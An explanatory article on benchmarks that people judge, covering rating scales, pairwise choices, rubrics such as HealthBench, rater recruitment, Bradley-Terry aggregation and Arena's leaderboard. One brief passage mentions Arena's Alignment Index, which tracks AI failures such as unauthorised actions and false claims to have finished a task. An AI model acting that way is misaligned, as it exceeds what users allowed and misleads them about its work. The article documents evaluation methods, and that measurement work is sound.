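# Benchmarks judged by people: rating the coherence, relevance and ethics of language model outputs

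## What is a benchmark judged by people, and in what sense does it have no score?

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare AI systems. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, the test consists of a set of prompts (questions or instructions) and a procedure that turns the models' replies, called outputs, into a result. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a benchmark as a dataset together with evaluation metrics and the processing steps around them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, includes the test's purpose in its definition, which is to use a task and a metric to represent a phenomenon of interest, often one that nobody can observe directly. In GSM8K, one of the review's examples, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set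 of grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the correct one on file.

In most benchmarks, a computer marks the outputs. Bean and colleagues found exact match in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and in 40.7% it was the only metric. Other benchmarks depend on raters (also called annotators or evaluators), who read the outputs and judge them on some quality, called the criterion. This may be coherence (whether the parts of the text fit together), relevance (whether it deals with what the user asked) or ethical acceptability. A human-judged benchmark is a set of test prompts whose outputs people assess, with no answer key or formula that yields the score. Benchmarks that rely on human ratings alone are rare. Human ratings were used in 13.0% of the reviewed benchmarks and were the only metric in 1.8%.

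### A question with a key and a request for advice

Suppose a test asks a model which planet is closest to the Sun and offers four answers: (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Earth and (D) Mars. Whoever wrote the test has recorded B in an answer key, the list of correct answers. A program marks the model's answer 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The model's result is the share of ones, so 870 right answers out of 1,000 give 87%, and anybody who runs the program again on the same outputs gets the same result. An automatic metric is a measure like this one, which a program computes without a person reading the outputs. A fully quantitative benchmark is one whose whole result comes from a rule fixed in advance. A person still had to decide that B was right, but did so once, before any model had answered, and that decision applies to every model that takes the test.

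Suppose a user writes that her brother, who has not repaid two earlier loans, wants a third, and that she is afraid of losing him if she refuses. The model replies with 300 words of advice. A good reply might recommend refusing and suggest how to word it. An equally good one might propose a smaller loan with written repayment dates, or ask what the money is for before recommending anything. Nobody could write out all the acceptable replies beforehand. A list of points that a reply should contain would help somewhat, but a reply can contain every point and still contradict itself or advise her to lie to her brother.

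So a person has to read it. The text a rater judges is called an item. Here it is a single reply, but it can also be two or more replies to compare. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of research on computer-written text, describes a five-point scale as a common way to rate quality. Suppose three raters use such a scale to rate the coherence of the reply about the loan. Two give it 4 and one gives it 2, so the mean is 3.3. Three other raters might have given the same 300 words a mean of 4.0.

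### What "without predefined numerical scores" can mean

*BenchmarkCards* proposes a standard form for documenting benchmarks. In its account of methodology, Sokol and colleagues write that some benchmarks rely on human evaluation of aspects such as coherence, relevance or ethical considerations "without predefined numerical scores". They name no benchmark that fits this description, and their two worked examples both have computed scores. The phrase can be read in several ways, which differ in what results the people running the test end up with.

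On one reading, "no score" means that the result stays in words. Raters comment on the outputs, or researchers describe and sort the failures, which is called error analysis. In *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers have evaluated generated text, Reiter (2026) counts free-text comments and error analysis among the qualitative methods already in use, and mentions interviews and focus groups as rarer ones. For the reply about the loan, the result might be a comment that the third paragraph withdraws the recommendation made in the first. That comment is useful to someone who wants to repair the model, but finding out which of two models is better takes a further step.

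"No score" can also mean that the result is a category or a preference, with no number for any single item. The rater marks a reply acceptable or unacceptable, or picks the better of two replies. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, members of the public compare replies from two models and vote for one. Choosing between outputs or ranking them is relative judgement, whereas in direct rating the rater judges one output by itself.

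Finally, a benchmark may have many numerical scores, all of them derived from people's judgements. An early example is *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), which John B. Carroll conducted for ALPAC, an American advisory committee on machine translation. He took six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machine, and had 36 trained raters judge sentences from them. Each rater judged the intelligibility of 144 sentences on a nine-point scale. Every point had its own description, from a sentence that reads like ordinary text (9) to one that remains unintelligible however long it is studied (1). Carroll measured fidelity to the Russian indirectly, by then having the raters judge how much information the original sentence added to the translation. Among the 18 raters who knew no Russian, the human translations received mean intelligibility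 ratings of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Because Carroll fixed his scale before the experiment began, a literal reading of "without predefined numerical scores" would exclude his study, even though its scores came entirely from people's judgements.

Most real evaluations resemble Carroll's in this respect, including many that start from words or choices. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, from biology to law, to compare pairs of paragraph-length answers. The experts chose the better answer in each pair and wrote a paragraph justifying the choice. The researchers then turned the choices into percentages. Where one answer came from a language model and the other from a person, the experts preferred the model's in 61.8% of cases. The researchers also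 counted which qualities the experts mentioned in 50 of the written justifications. Factual accuracy appeared in 36 of them, compared with 20 of 50 from non-expert raters in an earlier study.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers that used human evaluation on longer generated texts. The papers collected judgements as yes-or-no answers (26%), choices between two outputs (22%), ratings on Likert scales, which have a few graded steps (22%), ratings on other numeric scales (21%), categories (13%) and rankings (3%), and some used more than one form. Researchers can count or average judgements in all of these forms. The sample covers more than benchmarks, so the shares are only a rough guide, but they fit Reiter's judgement that evaluation in the field is "almost always quantitative".

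What a human-judged benchmark lacks is therefore something narrower than numbers. It lacks a scoring rule that works independently of the raters. In a fully quantitative benchmark with a key one can write

score = f(output, key),

where f is a program. In a human-judged benchmark the corresponding line is

score = g(j₁, j₂, …, jₙ),

where each j is one rater's judgement of the output and g is the step that combines them. The combining step can be as predefined as any answer key. It may be a mean, a majority vote or a share of wins. The judgements cannot, because they come into being only when somebody reads the output, and a different reader may supply a different one.

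A benchmark can be fully quantitative without an answer key. RealToxicityPrompts, one of the two worked examples in *BenchmarkCards*, has models continue 100,000 opening passages, some harmless and some likely to draw abusive text. No key lists the right continuations, but a classifier, a program that assigns each text a toxicity value, does all the scoring. That makes the benchmark quantitative regardless of how well the classifier measures toxicity.

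### Why word overlap cannot replace the rater

If a program can score open-ended text for toxicity, perhaps one can also score advice for quality. The oldest method replaces the answer key with a reference, an example of a good output usually written by a person, and measures how many words the model's output shares with it. The best-known metrics of this kind are BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries.

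BLEU works with n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, p₁ to p₄, and combines the four:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼.

The factor BP is a penalty for brevity. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP equals 1 when c is greater than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. One version of ROUGE, called ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between.

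BLEU can score a sentence that reverses the reference advice far above a sensible alternative. Suppose the reference for the loan question is "Ask him for a written plan before you lend more." One model writes "Say no kindly and offer to help with his budget", which shares no words with the reference and scores 0. Another writes "Never ask him for a written plan before you lend more." Ten of its eleven words match the reference, as do nine of its ten pairs of consecutive words, eight of its nine triples and seven of its eight runs of four. The product of these four shares is 7/11, and BLEU is the fourth root of that product, about 0.89 out of 1.

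The same thing happens in real conversations. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which somebody suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something active, while the model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both are natural replies, but they share no words, so the model gets a BLEU score of 0. Overlap metrics assume that valid replies use similar wording. That assumption is tolerable for translation, where the source text restricts what a translator can write, but poor for conversation. Liu and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the metrics and human ratings, which is 1 when two measures put the replies in the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. BLEU reached 0.34 on Twitter conversations and 0.12 on technical discussions about the Ubuntu operating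 system, and the second figure was indistinguishable from zero. When the human raters were split randomly into two halves, the ratings from each half correlated at about 0.95.

Those dialogue systems are obsolete, but the metrics still do poorly on open questions with newer models. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected answers from seven language models and had people rate them for correctness and informativeness. On factual questions with closed answers, ROUGE-L had an overall rank correlation of 0.56 with the human ratings. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, which allow many more good answers, the correlation was −0.08 overall and ranged from −0.14 to 0.29 for individual models. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, ROUGE picked the answer that experts preferred in 58% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.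 Always picking the longer answer matched the experts' preference in 68% of pairs, and the experts agreed with one another 80% of the time.

Some evidence does favor BLEU. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, using up to five references per prompt, all written by language models. With five references, BLEU agreed with the human voter 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply. Two reward models, neural networks that learn from large collections of human preferences to predict new ones, did only a few points better than BLEU. The result depends heavily on the references, and a single one from a very weak model lowered agreement to 60.9%. Five strong references cover more of the possible good replies than one does, and matching them raises the scores of replies with correct facts and proper formatting, which voters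 like.

That result shows that overlap metrics have some use on open-ended text, but not that they can score coherence or ethics. It concerns overall preference between two replies, and it leaves about one vote in four unexplained. The reply that recommends a refusal in words none of the five references use still gets little credit. Adding references also doesn't solve the problem Reiter raises, that closeness to a human text is no longer a sensible measure of quality where a model may write better than people do.

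Even so, automatic metrics largely displaced human raters for a time. Carroll's method of the 1960s was slow and needed trained people, while BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing. Reiter recounts that by 2010 papers on translation and summarisation had to report these metrics, and human evaluation had become unusual at the field's main conferences. Open-ended chat models have since made reference texts a much weaker yardstick, but automatic metrics remain common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them. Human evaluation appeared in 43% of the papers from 2025, down from 51% earlier in the period. AI judges, which are language models that rate outputs in place of a person, appeared in 46% of the 2025 papers.

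## How are the judgements collected?

Before any rater reads an output, the designers of a human-judged benchmark choose the prompts, produce the outputs, define the criteria, decide what kind of answer a rater can give, and recruit the raters. Each of these steps can change the result even if the models stay the same.

### Prompts, outputs and criteria

The choice of prompts limits what anyone can conclude from the results. Each round of *TuringAdvice* (2020), a test of how well models give advice, used 200 popular requests for help posted on Reddit in the previous two weeks. Such prompts reflect what people really ask and are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Other researchers choose prompts for their difficulty. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) uses medical tasks written by experts, and kept only those on which three leading models averaged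 below 0.60 out of 1. This leaves room for better models to score higher, but because the selection guarantees their low averages, those scores don't show how the three models handle ordinary questions.

A model may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, so designers also have to decide how many outputs to collect. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers judge legal documents written by a model, and generated 50 versions of each document so that one unusually good version could not decide the result. Designers usually hide which model wrote an output, as in *Style Over Substance* (2023), because raters might otherwise judge the model's reputation. Even so, a regular user may recognise a model by its style.

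One reply can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Suppose a model answers the woman whose brother wants a third loan:

> Tell him kindly that you can't lend him any more, and say that your savings are gone. Offer to go through his budget with him. If he gets upset, lend him half.

The reply is relevant but not very coherent, because its last sentence contradicts its first. It is also ethically doubtful, because she never wrote that her savings were gone, so the reply recommends what looks like a lie. Raters who have to give one overall verdict must weigh these qualities against each other, and they may do so differently. Rating each quality separately avoids that problem if the raters understand the criteria as the designers do.

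Judges often don't understand a criterion in the way the researchers intended. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at the German institute Fraunhofer IIS asked 20 people to judge, among other things, how honest some texts were. The researchers had defined honesty as a combination of correctness, relevance, completeness and adherence to a source text. In interviews afterwards, 45% of the participants said they had difficulty deciding whether a text was honest. They associated honesty with emotions, or thought they would need to know the writer's intentions. Some participants also struggled to separate readability from fluency, although they had definitions of both.

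### The forms a judgement can take

The table shows eight ways of asking about the loan reply. Where the rater compares several replies, it is reply A.

| Form | Question the rater sees | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is this reply coherent? | No |
| 1 to 5 scale | How coherent is this reply, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely)? | 2 |
| 0 to 100 slider | How coherent is this reply? Move the slider. | 35 |
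| Choice between two | Which reply gives better advice, A or B? | B |
| Best-worst choice | Which of these four replies is the best, and which is the worst? | Best C, worst A |
| Marked spans | Highlight any words that contradict the rest or give harmful advice. | "say that your savings are gone"; "lend him half" |
| Rubric | Does the reply suggest a way to help other than lending money? (one of several points) | Yes |
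| Free comment | What is good or bad about this reply? | "The last sentence undoes the first." |

A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but the loan reply gets the same "no" as a string of random words. A five-point scale separates the two cases, but one rater may give 3 to a reply with a single contradiction while another gives it 2. Designers can reduce this disagreement by describing the levels. In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), raters read descriptions and examples of texts at different levels of the scale before scoring stories and summaries from 1 to 5. A slider lets raters record smaller differences, such as 35 for one reply and 40 for another. Few people can stay that precise over dozens of replies, so some of the extra detail is probably noise.

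Raters who choose between two replies don't need to agree on what a 3 means, and they can notice small differences more easily with both texts on the screen. But their choice doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether either reply is any good. If reply B tells the woman never to speak to her brother again, A may win despite the lie. The choice also doesn't show the rater's reasons. In *DSArena* (2026), users cast 2,038 votes between data analysis reports written by AI models. To find the reasons for such votes, the researchers had to examine separately the pairs in which one report had better charts and the other was more correct.

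Best-worst choice collects more comparisons per screen. When a rater picks the best and worst of four replies, those two choices rank five of the six possible pairs, because the best reply beats the other three and the middle two beat the worst. They don't show which of the middle two is better, or whether the whole set is good or bad.

A rater can mark spans of a reply to show exactly where it goes wrong, but can't mark something that is missing, such as a question about what the brother needs the money for. Free comments let the rater mention the omission or raise a point the designers never considered. However, comments from different people are hard to compare.

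### Six methods on the same texts

Popp and colleagues tested whether the form of response changes the result. They gave four models a short text from their organisation's intranet and asked them why people conduct listening tests, which are tests of audio quality. They then selected one of the best and one of the worst of each model's 20 replies. Twenty people judged these eight texts in four groups of five, each group using a different method. Three groups used ten criteria, while the best-worst group judged only honesty and comprehensibility. The researchers also used two qualitative methods with all participants, optional written comments and interviews afterwards. The table gives the results of the other four methods, along with the researchers' estimates of how many raters a proper comparison of the four models would need and what it would cost at €12 an hour.

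| Method | Mean time per rater | Models from best to worst | Raters needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 scale | 26 minutes | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral | 32 | €169 |
| Yes or no | 33 minutes | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral | 382 | €2,492 |
| Best-worst choice | 38 minutes | GPT-4, Mistral, Llama 2, Luminous | 285 | €2,179 |
| Choice between two | 61 minutes | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama 2, Mistral | 299 | €3,673 |

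GPT-4 came first under every method, but each of the other three models came second under at least one. (The paper's text ranks Mistral last under every method, but the best-worst scores in its appendix rank it second.) These changes in order are weak evidence about the methods, because each method had its own five raters and the lower scores were close together. On the five-point scale, the other three models averaged 2.89, 2.81 and 2.72. The researchers note that five raters per method are too few to compare the models.

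GPT-4's first place depended heavily on how the researchers selected the texts. Its two texts averaged 3.98 and 3.90 on the five-point scale. The better text from Luminous averaged 4.22, but its worse one, which contained only the letters A to E, averaged 1.40. If the researchers had shown only each model's better text, Luminous would have come first and GPT-4 last under three of the four methods. In this study, the choice of texts mattered more than the form of response.

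The study is more informative about effort. Comparing n texts in all pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for eight texts. With ten criteria, each rater had to make 280 choices, compared with 80 ratings on the five-point scale. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim. Two of the five who answered yes or no wanted something in between, such as "partly true". The estimated numbers of raters are rough because they too are based on five people per method.

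Popp and colleagues conclude that all four methods gave valid results, because the scores correlated (between 0.55 and 0.64) with the texts' similarity to a reference answer. This test is lenient, because the researchers had used the same similarity measure to pick the bad texts, and almost any method would rank a list of letters below a sentence.

The interviews revealed problems that the scores could not show. Many participants were unsure whether to compare a reply with the source text or with the question. Some could finish only after a supervisor explained the task. Few wrote comments without a reminder, so the researchers recommend combining a rating scale with spoken feedback.

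### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question with a list of specific criteria, each worth a set number of points. For the loan question, the rubric's author might award 5 points for a clear recommendation, 3 for suggesting how to word it and 2 for offering help other than money, and deduct 4 for advice to deceive the brother. The model's reply earns the 3 and the 2 but loses 4. Its total is 1 out of 10 if the rater decides that the last sentence makes the recommendation unclear, or 6 if the rater accepts the first sentence as a clear recommendation.

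HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies this method to medical advice. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians and that it contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 different criteria. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible, according to *TheraAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark. A language model, not a physician, normally checks whether a reply meets each criterion.

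A rubric moves most of the human judgement from rating replies to writing the rubric. Someone using a five-point scale decides while reading both what matters and how well the reply does. A rubric's writer decides what matters before seeing the reply, for instance that a lie loses 4 points and an offer of practical help earns 2. Whoever applies the rubric only has to decide whether the reply contains each item, though this still takes judgement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had checked the same reply against the same criterion, and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of them.

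Some designers set rules for writing rubrics. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), rubric writers had to avoid overlapping criteria, so that a reply would not lose points twice for one error, and split any criterion that joined two conditions with "and". For example, "The reply is kind and practical" would become two criteria. For *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models*, a clinician weighted each criterion from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician checked the weights and looked for missing criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail, including subjective wording, badly chosen weights and criteria that a model can satisfy without giving a good answer.

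Missing criteria are the hardest of these failures to prevent. If the loan rubric had lacked a criterion about lying, the reply would have scored 4 points more. Farrow, Li and colleagues measured this effect in medicine in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). They inserted one error, such as a wrong dose, into each of a model's answers to HealthBench questions. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common outcome was a tie between the original answer and the altered one. With ties counted as half a win, the original scored higher in 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The result was close to chance for HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor based on clinicians' real chats. Its rubrics have about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench. AI models did the scoring and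 may have caused some of the misses, but ties remained the most common outcome when the researchers repeated the HealthBench test with two other models.

Rubrics can also do worse than a simple choice. In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had a model write legal documents at three levels of quality, by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth and precision. Fifty-one lawyers judged the documents, using a rubric for some tasks and choosing between two documents for others. Their choices favoured the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time, and their rubric scores 54.2%, again counting ties as half. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric 4.7. Comparing pairs was quick here because the lawyers had only three documents per task and one question per pair, whereas the Fraunhofer raters had eight texts and ten criteria.

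Length explains part of the lawyers' success, since the better documents were also longer. The researchers collected 300 more comparisons in which they had made the better document the shorter one, and estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Thorough legal documents need more space, so this is not necessarily a bias, but it makes the gap between the methods harder to interpret. The rubrics may also have covered different qualities from the ones the researchers varied. Rubrics are still more useful than comparisons to a lawyer who wants to know why a document is poor, because they show which criteria it failed.

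### Who rates

Raters may be crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), students, experts in the subject or the researchers themselves. Mei and colleagues found that, of the papers that described their raters, 50% used experts, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors. Students are easy for a university to recruit, but they are younger and better educated than the public that uses chatbots.

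Crowd workers are plentiful and cheap, and designers usually screen them. *Style Over Substance* used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work marketplace, and accepted only workers who had completed over 5,000 assignments with a success rate of at least 99%. It allowed each worker at most 20 judgements and ended up with 377 workers. *TuringAdvice* required a qualification exam, paid at least $15 an hour and gave workers feedback.

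Doubts about crowd workers grew as models improved. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 untrained workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. They were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, no better than guessing. In a sample of their explanations, they mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content. Three kinds of short training (instructions, practice examples and paired examples) raised accuracy to 55% at most. In the same year, Karpinska and colleagues needed expert raters such as English teachers to distinguish human from generated text, according to the survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022). These results suggest that untrained readers attend to the surface of a text, where models now make few mistakes. They don't show that lay ratings are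 worthless, because guessing who wrote a text is a different task from judging its quality.

More recent evidence on lay ratings of quality is also unfavourable. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared crowd workers' ratings of summaries with those of experts. The crowd's ratings did not follow the experts' on coherence, relevance, fluency or consistency. On consistency, agreement was −0.35, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. An AI judge, Gemma 3, reached 0.65. The workers' most frequent score was 4 on every criterion, which suggests that they rated their general impression of a summary instead of judging each criterion separately. These results concern summaries and treat the experts as correct, so they don't settle what lay people can judge in the output of today's strongest models. Members of the public can still say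 which of two replies they prefer, and that may be the right question for a consumer product, but judging whether a medical or legal answer is correct requires the relevant training.

Experts can still find serious faults in strong models. For *EuroExec* (2026), they spent more than 4,000 hours evaluating answers to 413 questions about business decisions. The best of six leading models solved about half of the questions, while human experts solved over 90%. Expert evaluation is expensive. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' 242 hours of work at about $48,500, although many of the lawyers worked for free.

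Researchers sometimes do the rating themselves. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three of the paper's authors, one of them a senior professor of communications, each made 1,050 judgements using the same questions and scales as crowd workers. Authors understand the criteria best, but they also hope for a particular result, so it is especially important to hide the source of each output from them.

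### Order, pilots and attention

The order in which raters see the outputs can affect their judgements. The loan reply looks better after a list of random letters than after excellent advice. Designers therefore shuffle the outputs separately for each rater, so that no model always benefits from its position. In JudgmentBench, the lawyers also received the tasks in random order and alternated between rubrics and choices, so that tiredness would not affect one method more than the other.

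A pilot, a small trial before the real evaluation, reveals instructions that people misread. In their pilot, Popp and colleagues noticed that the poor quality of some texts confused testers, so they added a warning that the texts might not meet expectations. Participants were still confused about the task later, so the pilot had not revealed every problem. Longer training is another remedy. Before Mei and colleagues analysed how papers report human evaluation, the people who would read the papers practised for three weeks. They all worked through the same ten papers, discussed their differences with the lead researchers and then tried five more.

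Finally, designers need to know whether raters read the texts. The *Style Over Substance* researchers blocked any answer for the first 20 seconds. For *In BLOOM* (2023), in which crowd workers rated the coherence of Chinese song lyrics, each worker had to summarise the lyrics first and later pick out the statement "I can read Chinese" from a list. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed either check. Clark and colleagues read the workers' explanations and rejected 18.6% of participants, for example because they had copied text from the task or written something too vague to interpret. Written checks are weaker now that a worker can have a chatbot write the summary or explanation. They also don't catch raters who read carefully but judge the wrong quality, such as spelling instead of coherence.

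## How do separate judgements become a ranking or a verdict?

When the raters have finished, the designers need to combine hundreds or thousands of separate judgements into one result. Most use simple arithmetic, but the choice of rule matters because two rules can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Averages, majorities and best-worst scores

Suppose three raters score the coherence of two replies to the loan question on a five-point scale. Reply A gets 2, 4 and 4, and reply B gets 3, 3 and 3. A has the higher mean, 3.33 against 3.00. But taking the mean treats every step on the scale as equally large, and the raters may not see the steps that way. If 2 means "hard to follow" and 3 means "clear enough", the step between them may be three times as large as the step from 3 to 4. Replacing the scores 2, 3 and 4 with 0, 3 and 4 would reflect this. A's mean then drops to 2.67 while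 B's stays at 3.00, so the same judgements now put B ahead.

The median, or middle rating, avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the steps. By median, A leads 4 to 3. But the median doesn't reflect how bad A's lowest rating was, and on a five-point scale it leaves many models tied. The objection to means matters mostly when the gap is small. Carroll's best human translation led his best machine translation by more than two points, which unequal steps are unlikely to reverse, but they could easily reverse the 0.08-point gap between two of the models in the Fraunhofer study.

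A model's mean score also depends on who rated it. If a strict rater sees more of one model's replies, that model's mean falls. Designers can prevent this by having everybody rate every model, or reduce it by subtracting each rater's average from their scores.

For yes-or-no questions and categories, the usual rule is a majority vote. Voting corrects individual mistakes as long as they are independent and most raters are usually right. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But if raters misunderstand the criterion and are each right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. The result also doesn't show how close the vote was. A model whose replies all pass by two votes to one gets the same 100% as a model whose replies all pass unanimously, and on moral questions the outvoted raters may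 have had good reasons.

Best-worst choices have a rule of their own:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

If a reply appears in 20 sets of four, and raters choose it as the best in 9 and the worst in 3, it scores (9 − 3)/20 = 0.30. Scores range from −1 to 1. A reply scores 0 if raters choose it as best and worst equally often, or if they never choose it as either.

### From pairwise votes to ratings

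With choices between two replies, one can simply count each model's wins. That is misleading if the models face different opponents, because winning 60% of the time against weak models may be less impressive than winning 50% against strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, takes the opponents into account. It gives each competitor i a single number for its strength, θᵢ, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths:

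P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Leaderboards usually convert these strengths to a scale borrowed from chess, where the gap between two models is 400 × log₁₀(odds) and the odds are wins divided by losses. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5, so A's rating is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points, higher. If B beats C in 75 of 100 votes, the odds are 3 and the gap is about 191 points. Adding the gaps, which is the same as multiplying the odds, predicts how A would do against C even though nobody has compared them. The odds for A are 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, so A should beat C in 4.5/5.5 of votes, or about 82%.

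These gaps are uncertain when there are few votes. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the 95% confidence interval for A's true share of wins runs from 50.4% to 69.6%, which corresponds to a lead of about 3 to 144 rating points. With 10,000 votes and the same share of wins, the interval would narrow to about 64 to 77 points.

When many models have played one another, no set of ratings matches every result exactly, so a program searches for the ratings that make the votes most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the operators of a leaderboard have to fix one rating themselves. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena gave the model Mixtral 8x7B a rating of 1,114 and counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

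A single number per model cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose one voter prefers A to B to C, a second prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. Each voter is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Bradley-Terry gives the three models equal ratings and predicts an even split for every pair. When the margins are unequal, the ranking can contradict the votes. If A beats B in 75 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 and C beats A in 60, Bradley-Terry ranks A first, C second and B third, because that is the order of their total wins. It therefore places C above B and A above C, although most voters preferred B to C and C to A. Readers can see this in the results for each pair, but not on a leaderboard that shows only ratings.

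### Arena, the largest case

Arena is the best-known ranking built on such votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. When it took its present name in January 2026, it reported more than 5 million monthly users. Visitors vote on replies to their own prompts without knowing which models wrote them, and can declare a tie. Under the policy set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it appears in the ranking.

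Arena doesn't count every vote. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several filters. One removes surplus copies of very common prompts, which account for about 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which users try to find out which model is replying, and a third removes votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. When it fits the ratings, Arena also gives less weight to votes on pairs of models that are compared often.

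Some biases remain in the votes that pass the filters, and Arena tries to estimate and subtract them. The most important is a preference for long replies. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the site described how it adds the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

Judgements between pairs of outputs can be turned into a ranking by estimating a score θ for each language model while adjusting for output length. The probability that A's output is preferred to B's is P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γz)), where z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B) and γ is the estimated effect of length on the judgements. The language models are then ranked by θ.

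Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives a 20-word difference more weight between short replies than between long ones. The absolute value of z is 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 words, and 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 words. The program estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the models' strengths. If voters generally favour longer replies, γ accounts for that preference, so it no longer raises a wordy model's rating. LMSYS treated headings, bold text and lists in the same way, but length had about eight times as large an effect as any of these. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

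This correction can also remove credit that a model deserves, because the formula cannot distinguish a reply that explains its reasoning at length from one that is padded. LMSYS acknowledged the problem and hoped to run experiments that vary length at random. Other biases are easier to correct. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these chats, voters favoured the reply on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each of these biases.

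By late 2026 the leading models had very close scores. On 23 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a seven-point lead means winning 51% of votes. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 29th place with 1482, would win about 44% of votes against the leader. In early September, IT之家 reported scores of 1507 ± 5 and 1505 ± 4 for the top two models, based on 27,189 and 72,099 votes. With a gap that small, a user would be almost equally likely to prefer either model.

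Arena also sells detailed performance analyses to AI developers and other companies, so some of its customers have a stake in its rankings. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*, reports that Arena's annualised revenue, which comes from these analyses, reached $100 million in June 2026. Its newer rankings rely less on votes. Agent Arena, introduced in June 2026, ranks models by what happens while they carry out tasks, such as how often users have to correct them. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which covers failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

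### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed criticism of the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. They found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

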